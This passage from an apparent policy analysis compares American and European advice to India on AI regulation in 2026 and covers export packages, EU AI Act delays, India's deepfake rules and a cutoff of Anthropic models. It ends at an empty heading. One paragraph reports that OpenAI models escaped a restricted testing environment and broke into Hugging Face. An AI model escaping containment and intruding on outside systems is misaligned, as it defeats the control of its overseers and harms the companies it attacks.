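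The US is making the offer through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025 and the Commerce Department runs. Trump had already repealed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which limited exports of advanced chips and, as Kratsios reminded his audience, put India in a second tier of countries.

In Incheon, Kratsios listed the contents of an export package: chips and servers, storage, cloud services and networks, systems for preparing and labelling data, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as education, health care and farming. A health ministry that wanted AI in rural clinics could in principle buy everything in one deal, from the servers to the program the nurse uses. The programme was still at an early stage in February 2026. According to Digital Watch, Kimmitt told the exports panel in New Delhi that his department had asked companies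 for advice, had received hundreds of replies and would next invite proposals.

Washington is also prepared to help buyers pay. In Incheon, Kratsios mentioned direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which covers an investor against events such as a government seizing the project. In New Delhi, he said several agencies had started AI programmes: the International Development Finance Corporation, the Export-Import Bank, the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation. In its announcement, the White House left out the last two and named the State Department and the Small Business Administration instead. Both lists include the new fund at the World Bank.

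The offer to include foreign companies in the packages is called the National Champions Initiative. Kratsios said that no country should have to choose between buying a complete stack and developing its own AI. Kimmitt explained that the United States would supply the underlying technology and the local company would build on it. The Peace Corps volunteers, who form the Tech Prosperity Corps, are to give "last-mile support", which means getting a system that works in principle into daily use in a public service. The financing and the volunteers address the shortages of money and skills that Kratsios had described, and in that respect the offer fits his diagnosis better than his complaints about regulation do.

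NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is the closest thing in the offer to regulation. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as making a purchase. The standards, which industry is to lead in developing, are meant to build public confidence in agents by letting those from different companies work together securely. The EU's standards have a legal duty behind them, but Kratsios did not mention one for NIST's, so a careless company could presumably ignore them unless its customers objected.

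Such standards could still spread widely. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", and that America must drive the adoption of its standards throughout the world. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that the United States wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". The two statements are consistent if countries choose American products freely and the standards come with them. For a small country, though, the result might be much the same as if the standards had been imposed, since it would have had little part in writing them. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticises the plan for generally seeking to make other countries dependent on American technology, and many Indians fear such dependence.

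A country can buy American chips and models and also regulate what companies do with them, as the EU's members do. Kratsios therefore presented governments in Incheon with a false choice between European rules and an American deal.

### Advice and the claim that governance must be local

Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the particular needs of particular people. This seems inconsistent with his telling other governments in New Delhi what kind of law to avoid.

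The best reply is that advice does not bind India. Kratsios can believe that only India should decide its AI law and still have an opinion about what it should decide. An international body with authority over AI, by contrast, could hold India to a rule that Indians no longer wanted. Macron also gave advice when he promoted the EU AI Act at the same summit, and this did not make India less independent.

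The reply is right about the speech. Neither Kratsios nor the White House made any of the new initiatives conditional on a country's AI laws when announcing them. But if local governance only means that each country decides for itself, it does little to support the rest of the American case. It is a reason not to copy any foreign model without thinking, including the American one, which relies on strong sector regulators that many countries lack. A country's own parliament could still debate and adapt a law like the EU's consistently with that principle, and Kratsios himself included "sovereign policies" in his description of real AI sovereignty. To show that such a parliament had made a mistake, he would have to rely on his claims about incumbents, poorer countries and adoption, which depend on evidence.

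He also seems to mean "national" when he says "local". The administration wants a single set of AI rules within the United States, and the IAPP reported that the Justice Department has set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A reasonable argument for this is that fifty sets of rules would give companies little clarity, which is also a reason for the EU to prefer one law to twenty-seven.

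On chips, the United States goes well beyond advice. In the Action Plan, the White House wanted allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell rivals goods that American companies may not sell them. Against allies that made such sales anyway, it proposed using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims control over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Shortly before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for some dealings in advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard. The aim is to stop China from using such chips through other countries.

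These measures determine who can use American technology but leave countries free to write their own laws on hiring software or deepfakes. Most governments control exports of sensitive goods, so the measures do not refute the reply. Still, a small country that depends on American chips might wonder how freely it could ignore American advice. The meaning of Trump's "we won't allow that to happen" depends on whether he said "globalist" or "robust" regulation. If he said "globalist", he was only refusing, as Kratsios had, to let international bodies govern AI. If he said "robust", he was threatening to block strict AI laws in other countries, and the administration could no longer say that it was only giving advice.

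## The European case for its law

### Macron and Virkkunen in New Delhi

Emmanuel Macron addressed the summit on Thursday 19 February, the day after Sriram Krishnan's panel and the day before Kratsios's main speech. He said Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation", contrary to what "some misinformed friends" had been saying. He did not name the friends. He described Europe as a place for innovation and investment that was also safe, and said "safe spaces win in the long run", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Davies, in *From Modi and Macron to the US*, took the remark as an answer to the charge that Europe overregulates AI.

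Most of Macron's speech was about what Europe builds. He cited €200 billion of European investment commitments and the French company Mistral, which makes large language models and was, he said, worth €12 billion. India had chosen small models that run on a phone and Europe large ones, but he saw both as choices for independence. Near the end, he asked for "appropriate rules to prevent abuse" and promised to keep shaping "the rules of the game" with allies such as India.

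His prediction that safe spaces will win has no date, so nothing that has happened since February could refute it. He also did not explain why they would win.

At the leaders' plenary, the EU's speaker said that the AI Act had created a single framework across 27 member states, giving companies legal certainty and citizens trust. They also mentioned 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that small companies and researchers can use free of charge. The speaker was presumably Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, who was due to join the plenary according to the Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen in India for summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). However, the summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) credits the statement to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president.

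In NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored*, an interview at the summit, Virkkunen added that AI is developing so fast that nobody can ignore the safety of society. She praised UPI, India's instant payment system, as something Europe could learn from. She and India's foreign minister also opened an office in New Delhi to help Indian students and technology workers move to Europe, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). Europe is short of technology workers, so its offer of partnership, like the American one, is self-interested.

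She did not ask India to copy the AI Act in either the plenary or the interview. She proposed "interoperable standards", which would let two countries with different laws recognise much of the same technical work. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, took a similar position. He was to speak at a side event on how other countries' approaches could "align with the European approach", according to ECDPM's *Beyond the 'Brussels Effect'* (2026). In Daily Excelsior's *EU, India can forge strong AI partnership* (2026), he also said that Europe and India both concentrate on putting AI to use. Kratsios went further at the plenary, where he wanted American technology, standards and governance models "to be adopted worldwide", according to Digital Watch's machine-made transcript. A day later, he said that governance must be local.

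### One law for 27 countries

Magnus Brunner, the EU's commissioner for internal affairs and migration, defended the Act in San Francisco in April 2026. Europe has "one AI Act for 450 million people", he said in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, while 340 million Americans have no federal AI law and different rules in different states. He said he did not think regulation was the enemy of innovation, because businesses also need some security and are in "the Wild West" without guardrails. He admitted that Europe can be slow and inflexible and had to learn from the United States about flexibility and innovation.

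The Bengaluru start-up with the hiring tool gets the benefit he described, because under the AI Act it needs only one set of documents to sell in Germany, France and Poland. If each country had its own AI law, the start-up would need three sets.

The argument assumes that the member states would otherwise have passed their own laws, which they probably would have, and that 27 national authorities will apply the EU law in the same way. Europe's experience with its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The GDPR also applies directly in every member state, yet national governments have added "heavy gold-plating" of their own, as Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, complained in a speech published in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025).

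Brunner's argument is also much weaker outside Europe. A country with one national parliament can already pass a single AI law of its own, so choosing the EU's would not make its rules more uniform. The argument would matter to a federation whose states were legislating separately, or to neighbouring countries that wanted a common market.

Brunner also offered companies regulatory certainty. The rules were uniform, but it was still unclear when the duties on high-risk systems would apply. They were due to start on 2 August. The member states and the Parliament had settled their negotiating positions on a delay in March, but did not reach a deal until 7 May, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A company in the audience that April could not know whether it had four months to prepare or twenty.

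### Trust and adoption

"For innovation to succeed, people must trust these technologies," Virkkunen told NDTV. The European Commission likewise presents the Act on its website as a way to let Europeans trust what AI has to offer. On this view, people avoid technology that might treat them unfairly, so making companies check for unfairness brings in customers who would otherwise have stayed away.

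Many governments outside Europe share this view. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told the plenary that technology moves at the speed of innovation but citizens move "at the speed of trust". Kratsios himself blamed slow AI adoption in America partly on a lack of trust.

The European case rests on the assumption that distrust holds people back from using AI and that a law can remove it. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, told the plenary that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. That fits the assumption badly, because those users had no AI Act to reassure them. But people can close a chatbot whenever they like, while a hospital that buys software for reading scans has far more to lose. It cannot easily inspect the software, and it will have to answer for the mistakes. Documents that the supplier must produce by law could well persuade such a buyer.

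The argument is weaker for hiring because job applicants do not choose whether an employer uses a ranking tool, so their distrust will hardly slow its adoption. Protecting applicants is the better reason to regulate the tool, whether or not regulation increases sales.

### Few duties for most systems

Europeans often answer the charge of overregulation by pointing out how much AI the Act doesn't regulate. In a fair description of the law, Virkkunen told NDTV that most AI systems pose "low or no risk" and that only those that deeply affect people's lives must meet strict standards and undergo testing before sale.

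But this defence holds only if the number of systems is the right thing to count. Suppose a bank runs forty AI programs and only the one that scores loan applicants is high-risk. The Act hardly affects the other 39, but the scoring program may be worth more to the bank than all of them combined. The high-risk areas include hiring, lending, education and some medical devices, where AI might do a great deal of good as well as harm.

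The argument also depends on companies being able to find out cheaply whether the law's heavier obligations apply to them. Without the Commission's late guidelines, a cautious start-up might have to pay a lawyer to learn that it had almost no obligations.

### Protection before harm occurs

The EU and Washington disagree most deeply about when to regulate. According to Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, EU digital laws restrict companies in advance to prevent harm that may be irreversible, whereas American regulators tend to wait for evidence of harm. For AI specifically, the European Commission argues that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly, for example when they applied for a job or a public benefit. The Commission accepts that older laws give some protection but calls it "insufficient".

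If the Bengaluru start-up's tool ranks a woman eightieth out of a hundred applicants and she is rejected, she can in principle sue, because European law already forbids sex discrimination in hiring. But if the tool disadvantages mothers by marking people down for a gap in employment, she cannot see this from her own case. The pattern would show only in thousands of rankings, which the start-up and its customers hold. Prevention and lawsuits are less opposed than the debate suggests, because the Act's duties to test for bias and keep logs might prevent the discrimination and, if they failed, would at least leave records that a court could use.

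This argument assumes that legislators can foresee which uses will go wrong, that the tests will find the faults, and that the checks cost less than the harm they prevent. EPICENTER (2025), a network of free-market think tanks, doubts all three assumptions. It objects to the precautionary principle, under which a product "must be proven safe" before anyone may adopt it, and argues that regulating for the worst outcome also prevents the best one. This objection fits the AI Act poorly, since the start-up assesses its own tool and can sell it without asking permission. But self-assessment also weakens the European argument, because a careless company can sign the declaration and may never be inspected.

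The Act faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Satariano and Kang of the New York Times found it unclear how the law applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. They also found that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

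Virkkunen nevertheless said in October that the existing rules are adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The break-in is a good argument for acting before harm occurs, since no lawsuit afterwards could have stopped it. But it does little to support the law as written, which may not have covered the stage at which the break-in happened.

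### Critics inside Europe

Some of the Act's sharpest critics want Europe to succeed in AI. In the same New Delhi plenary session as the EU's statement, Busch said Sweden wanted to move away from the "micromanagement" in some European lawmaking.

Draghi is the most influential of these critics. His report on Europe's competitiveness, which von der Leyen had requested, was published in September 2024. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, in a passage that Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*. He complained that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance, and that this most burdens young companies trying to grow. He cited the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models as one example.

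The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that Draghi also objected to unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR. For instance, a company that uses data about ethnicity to test a hiring tool for bias has to satisfy both laws and may have to deal with two regulators.

In his report, Draghi called the ambitions of both laws praiseworthy in principle, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. On another occasion, he said of the same legislation that "we are killing our companies", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024).

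He was more specific a year later, in a speech in September 2025. He said the Act's bans had taken effect "without major complications", and that a code of practice and guidelines had clarified the duties of model developers. But he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted enforcement to depend on assessing models after the event, by their "demonstrated risks". This directly contradicts the argument for prevention, because the woman with the gap in her CV would have to wait until someone had demonstrated the discrimination.

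Draghi supported his case with research showing that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for European companies compared with American ones. He had no such figure for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which had not yet taken effect. He also blamed Europe's weakness on many other things, including industrial electricity at more than twice the American price and too little funding for growing companies. His case therefore supports simplifying and delaying the Act, but not the American advice to avoid copying it.

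Companies also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European firms, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, wrote to von der Leyen asking for a "two-year clock-stop", according to Euronews (2025). Dozens of start-ups and investors had published an open letter the month before, as Sifted reported. It is hard to dismiss all this as American lobbying, since the firms asking for a delay included Mistral, which Macron held up in New Delhi as proof that Europe can compete.

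Other Europeans, including civil rights campaigners, think the EU has given too much away. While the Commission was still considering a pause, critics warned that further delay would damage the EU's credibility as a leader in ethical and safe AI, according to the SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025). Because of the delay, people who apply for jobs between August 2026 and December 2027 go without the Act's main protections against faulty hiring tools. Tools sold in the meantime may escape the rules for much longer because of the exemption for those already on the market. Uuk reports that Voss complains the Commission has neglected liability, the rules on who pays when AI causes damage, and that other members of the Parliament have proposed adding such rules, which would give victims more help after they are harmed.

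### Why the EU is loosening the law

Anyone recommending the AI Act must explain why the EU loosened it before most of the high-risk duties began. The European Commission says it made the law easier to apply and kept its aims. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), it promises the same benefits for society, safety and fundamental rights, and says the new dates allow technical standards to be ready before companies must comply. The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and gave the same reason for the delay (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) agree that the changes neither suspend the Act nor amount to wholesale deregulation.

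On the other reading, the critics were right and the EU is slowly admitting it. Virkkunen herself called Europe's AI and data rules too "bureaucratic", according to The Stack's *EU tech chief says AI and data rules are too "bureaucratic"*. Satariano and Kang concluded that a law once hailed as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale. The changes are also part of a much wider retreat from regulation. European leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Commission has since proposed ten packages of cuts to rules in areas including farming, defence and chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). So the EU has conceded that it regulates too heavily in general, but this is weak evidence about its AI rules in particular.

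The critics were right that the EU made a serious mistake by setting a starting date before the standards existed. A government that copied the EU's method could easily make the same mistake.

The law's critics have won delays, but they have not persuaded legislators to give up preventive rules. The firms asked for a two-year delay and got sixteen months for the listed areas and twelve for products. Draghi wanted a pause with no fixed end and enforcement after the event, and got neither. The legislators kept the main duties and added a ban on intimate images made without consent, which Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called a key part of its mandate, as the European Parliament reported. According to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), the EU wants to move faster without weakening the rules at the heart of its digital strategy. Virkkunen also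 told Axios in September that the United States is arriving at similar safeguards by other routes, which suggests she thinks Europe was right to want them.

The amendments could not reflect experience with the high-risk duties either, because no company has yet had to comply with them. Neither the critics nor the Commission can therefore cite actual cases, whether of start-ups that the duties ruined or of job applicants they protected. The next deadline will make it easier to choose between the two explanations, because if the standards are ready in 2027, the Commission will not be able to blame them for another postponement.

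## India's own approach and its worry about dependence

India had chosen its own approach before the Americans and Europeans made their cases in New Delhi. On 5 November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which are not legally binding. A committee of officials, academics and business people wrote the final version after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025).

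The committee concluded that India's existing laws can deal with many of the risks from AI. Fraud law, for example, still applies when the fraudster uses a cloned voice. The conclusion is not very surprising, since MeitY had told the committee to draw on existing laws, according to PIB, the government's press office. But the committee also saw gaps. It recommended reviewing the law on matters such as liability, copyright and the misuse of generative AI, and proposed an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

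According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, on 19 December 2025 that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. The government called its guidelines risk-based, which is also how the EU describes its Act, and listed bias, discrimination, exclusion and a lack of transparency among the possible harms. India and the EU therefore had much the same worries but disagreed about whether to address them with a new law.

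S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, gave the reasoning at an event in New Delhi on 20 January 2026. He said India would regulate "only when necessary", and that its constitutional framework lets each sector's regulator oversee AI in its own field, according to FPF. He mentioned the Securities and Exchange Board, which oversees the stock market, and the Reserve Bank, which oversees banks. The Reserve Bank has had a sandbox since 2022 for products that fall under more than one regulator.

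This is the sector-specific regulation that Kratsios recommends, and it leaves gaps. If the Bengaluru start-up sold its hiring tool to an Indian employer, no regulator like the Reserve Bank would oversee it, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on general law. Pawan Duggal, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, complains that the main statute, the Information Technology Act of 2000, has no clear rules on liability for AI, so courts have to stretch old provisions. He told the German broadcaster DW that India "urgently needs a comprehensive framework" and mentioned the EU AI Act as an example of a dedicated law, as Murali Krishnan (2026) reports in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*.

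Duggal's view was not the government's. India was not about to copy the EU AI Act in February 2026, so any American warning against doing so was more useful to other governments in the audience, or as advice on what India might do later.

### Binding rules on deepfakes

India did regulate one use of AI that month, and quite strictly. On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, MeitY amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that carry what other people post. The changes took effect on 20 February and created India's first binding duties specific to AI, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Because MeitY made them under the Information Technology Act, parliament did not have to pass a new law.

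The rules cover realistic audio, images and video made with AI. Platforms such as Instagram, Facebook and YouTube must label this material clearly, with a mark that nobody can remove or suppress. They must also block child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. When a court or a competent authority flags AI-generated content, the platform has three hours to take it down, or two if the material is sexual.

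India's deepfake rules are in some respects stricter than the EU AI Act, which sets no deadline in hours for removing a deepfake. The EU also regulates platforms under a separate law, though, the Digital Services Act. India's duty to block AI-made intimate images began more than nine months before the EU's ban on making them. The EU lets artists disclose a deepfake discreetly. In India, the Mumbai digital artist Prateek Mehta told DW that having to label every AI-generated piece felt like a straitjacket and made him second-guess what he posted.

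Critics object to the deadlines for opposite reasons. Prateek Waghre, a researcher at the Tech Global Institute, expects platforms to remove more content than they should, at the expense of Indians' rights. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its legal protection against liability for users' posts, so a moderator who has three hours and is unsure will usually delete the post. Other experts doubt that three hours is fast enough, because a fake can spread within minutes. Both objections may be right, since platforms could remove a lot of lawful speech and still fail to stop a fake video from spreading on the eve of an election.

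India's approach is therefore "light-touch" in that it regulates few uses of AI, but the rules it does impose are demanding. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants has no new duties, while a large video platform needs staff on call through the night.

### The agreement with Washington

On the day the deepfake rules took effect, S. Krishnan signed a joint statement with Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Sergio Gor, the American ambassador. The statement, called the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership, is a "bilateral addendum" to the Pax Silica Declaration, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026). NDTV reported that the two governments wanted to move "beyond the paralysis of fear" and wrote that the greatest risk to democracies was failing to lead in AI,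 not its rapid advance. They agreed to cooperate on minerals, energy and chips, and to encourage cross-border investment, including in data centres. India also hopes for easier access to advanced processors.

In a post that Asianet Newsable quoted in *US-India champion pro-innovation AI approach, sign key partnership*, Helberg wrote that the US and India "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance innovation and promote investment. They also "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment in which start-ups and platforms can test and expand quickly. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* describes this as a pledge to align the two countries' regulatory systems. Helberg's wording is weaker, since two countries can both promote innovation with quite different laws.

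The pledge almost certainly does not bind India legally. It is part of a joint statement, not a treaty, and it names no law that India must repeal or avoid. It is also too vague for anyone to prove a breach. For example, the European Commission says its amended AI Act will boost innovation, and an Indian minister could say the same of a similar law.

The pledge may matter more politically. If India proposes a strict AI law, American officials can quote the statement back to it, possibly during talks about chips or tariffs. Companies that dislike the law can do the same.

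India had good reasons to sign anyway. Raja Mohan, in *India and the United States*, points out that no other partner can offer India as much computing power, scientific research or private-sector innovation. In return, the United States wants India's engineers, data and market, and an alternative to China's near-monopoly on refining critical minerals. Both governments also needed to repair their relationship after quarrelling in 2025 over tariffs and Trump's part in the conflict between India and Pakistan that May. The regulatory pledge required little change from India because it described what the government was already doing. In June, India joined a similar statement by 35 countries, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026).

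### "If America doesn't like us"

Indians began objecting to Sriram Krishnan's "bedrock" remark the day before the signing, when Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote on X, "This is why brain drain is costly". He wanted India to fight hard to keep its next generation of talent. He may have been thinking of Sriram Krishnan, who, according to NewsX (2026), comes from Chennai, studied engineering in Tamil Nadu and began his career at Microsoft.

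Deepak Shenoy, who runs the investment firm Capitalmind, agreed with Vembu. He said India should and would build its own foundational models, the large general models that other products depend on. Business Today quoted him as saying that India needs "things that cannot be denied to us if America doesn't like us".

Pawan Khera, of the opposition Congress party, attacked Modi more than he attacked Sriram Krishnan. He summed up the proposal as "American AI infrastructure, Indian data" and said that Krishnan had openly spoken of making India a "puppet state" while the Indian government stayed silent about technological sovereignty. This exaggerates, because Krishnan had explicitly left room for India's strategic autonomy. But he did not say what would protect that autonomy if the US government changed its mind, which was Shenoy's worry.

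In these remarks, the three critics objected to depending on American products. They did not defend the European law or address the advice about regulation. An Indian founder could easily want both an Indian model and as few rules as possible.

### The loss of Anthropic's models in June

Less than four months later, Shenoy had a real case to point to. In early June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest and most advanced models from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic then cut off both models worldwide without warning, according to Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*. It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals.

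The directive was not aimed specifically at India, but the Indian government was exploring the use of Claude and encouraging companies and public services to take up AI. If the Bengaluru start-up had built its hiring tool on Fable 5, the tool would have stopped working for customers in both India and Germany, and the start-up would have had to find another model and test everything again.

S. Krishnan raised the matter in Washington, where he led India's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit. On 25 June he said "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" if India was to use the technology and make it available to others, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". He told Seth that access, once provided, "will not be cut off", and added, "I think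 that was an assurance."

The promise is weaker than it sounds. It is known from S. Krishnan's account of a conversation, and his "I think" suggests he may not have received a written guarantee. Washington decides who counts as a trusted partner, and a later administration could decide differently, as Trump did when he repealed Biden's limits on chip exports.

The assurance also covers only access that India already has. S. Krishnan said the Americans were considering a review of some models before release. Such a review would make sudden cutoffs less likely, because officials would raise their objections before anyone depended on the model. But it could also mean that India never gets the model, and the assurance as he described it would not prevent that.

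### Helberg's warning against building everything at home

Helberg argued in the same week that countries should worry less about owning their AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay of 23 June, Helberg (2026) criticised the United Nations for encouraging every country to have an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models. He imagined forty governments each pledging to build a national model, then spending billions on companies that all do the same thing in markets too small to support even one of them. In his scenario, the technology has moved on by the time they catch up.

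He repeated the warning a few days later at a US-India business forum in Washington. He said political voices overseas were "weaponising" the idea of sovereignty by taking it to mean rebuilding the entire stack at home. Countries that did this, he said, would spend billions of dollars to "reinvent something that already exists" and probably get a worse version. He preferred to define sovereignty as being a net contributor to the world's innovation. ANI's *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026) reports that he thought India was well placed for this because he saw it as the only country that rivals China in the depth of its engineering workforce.

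The economic argument is a good one. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a government that pays for a second-rate copy has less money for things its citizens would notice. Helberg's best example is 5G. The United States had no national company that could build the core equipment for the new mobile networks, so it bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the networks.

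But the example depends on who the suppliers were. The Americans could buy from several companies in friendly countries, none of which had just switched off its product worldwide. They also shut out China's Huawei because they did not trust it, at some cost to their own network operators. India could draw the opposite lesson, that a country should avoid relying on a supplier whose government might interfere. Helberg published his essay within weeks of the order on Anthropic's models and did not mention the order.

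He also treats a national model purely as a commercial product, and it may well be a waste of money on those terms. But Shenoy wants it partly as insurance, which few people regret buying even if they never make a claim. An Indian model a year behind the best would earn little abroad, but it could keep a hospital's records system running during a dispute with Washington. How much that is worth depends on how likely a cutoff is, and the events of June made one look more likely.

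Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most countries and recommends spreading dependence across several partners. Her example is a supercomputer that the Emirati technology group G42 agreed during the summit to set up in India. The funding is Emirati, the chips come from the American company Cerebras, and the data must stay in India under Indian rules. The government also plans to buy computing capacity itself. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, estimated demand at 10,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, with a first tender for 5,000, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

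Most such chips are American designs, so this changes India's dependence without ending it. A company can cut off access to a model on its servers abroad within hours, but chips already in an Indian data centre would keep working, as would any open model downloaded onto them. An export ban would therefore hurt gradually, as the equipment aged, and India would have time to look for other suppliers.

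### Does America's commercial interest count against its advice?

Critics who dismiss the American position as salesmanship can find plenty to quote in Helberg's essay. He expects American companies to stand alone at the frontier and to "keep what the frontier pays", including "fat margins" and "the commanding heights of the global economy". The White House put AI adoption, sovereignty and exports together in the title of its announcement from New Delhi, and the US government runs a programme to sell the American AI stack abroad.

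If someone has an interest in the outcome, that is a good reason to check what they say. It makes their opinion weaker evidence, but it does not make their statement false. American officials would probably object to an EU-style law in India whether or not it was good for Indians, so their objection is very weak evidence that the law would be bad for Indians.

Their arguments can still be good. Anyone can find out what testing and paperwork cost a small company without trusting Kratsios. But the value of the assurance that S. Krishnan brought back from Washington depends entirely on the good faith of the people who gave it. India should therefore be more suspicious of American promises about supply than of American arguments about regulation.

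America's gain from selling its stack is also clearer than its gain from India avoiding a European-style law. Kratsios argues that heavy regulation protects incumbents, and the largest incumbents in AI are American. If he is right, an Indian copy of the EU AI Act would shield those companies from Indian start-ups, and his advice to India went against their interests. The companies might still lose more from compliance costs than they would gain from weaker competition. But critics who accuse Washington of protecting its giants can't also accept, without qualification, its argument that regulation protects them.

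The EU also has an interest in India's choice. Its rules spread to other countries when companies apply them everywhere or governments copy them, a process known as the Brussels effect. When a country adopts rules like the EU's, European companies can reuse much of their existing paperwork to sell there, and their foreign competitors lose the advantage of lighter rules. European officials and standards bodies gain influence. Vembu's complaint applies to Europe too, since it is also recruiting Indian technology workers. Vembu runs a company that competes with American software firms. Everyone advising India has some interest in the outcome, so that alone is not a good reason to dismiss their advice.

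Neither side's advice on regulation would have kept Fable 5 running for India in June. The EU AI Act does not oblige a foreign company to keep supplying a model, and India's light rules did not prevent the loss of access.

### Towards an Indian AI law

S. Krishnan's principle of regulating only when necessary always left room for a law. On 3 July, eight days after his remarks in Washington, he said that existing laws had been adequate for India's initial concerns about AI and cybersecurity. But he also said, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He added that he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right".

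He gave new threats as the reason, not the dispute over access. At the same event he described a more ordinary case of remote control from abroad, in which people had misused three Chinese apps to disable battery-operated vehicles. Videos of immobilised e-rickshaws had spread online. The government asked Google and Apple to remove the apps from their stores, and it did not need an AI law to do so.

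Vaishnaw went further on 8 October, promising a consultation paper on regulation within a month. The paper would focus on safety and deepfakes, and also cover cyberattacks, psychological harm to users and worker training. He said that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution", which combines legal duties with technical tools such as software for detecting deepfakes. He added that industry would have to take primary responsibility.

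On 23 October he said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Ten months earlier, the government had told parliament that it did not need a general AI law. He also wanted human oversight of AI systems and called on countries with leading AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. This differs considerably from Kratsios's total rejection of global governance, although shared principles need not involve an international authority.

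The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in the technology. India does not yet have a bill, or even an official list of options.

The topics Vaishnaw listed for the paper do not suggest a copy of the EU AI Act. They did not include hiring or credit, which are central to the European law, and although he named banking and insurance among the industries adopting AI quickly, he proposed no duties for them. A law on deepfakes, cyberattacks and harm to users would be closer to borrowing a few of the Act's duties. If the ministry also wants to regulate the most advanced models, it can plan for them from the start, whereas the EU had to add rules for them to a law designed for something else.

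## Whether EU-style rules hold back innovation

People who say that the AI Act stifles innovation may mean that it costs companies money, that it keeps investment and products out of Europe, or that it explains why Europe trails the United States. Complying with the Act does cost money, but that does not prove the other two claims. A company can pay for the paperwork and still launch its product there, and investors may avoid Europe for reasons unrelated to AI law.

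### What compliance costs

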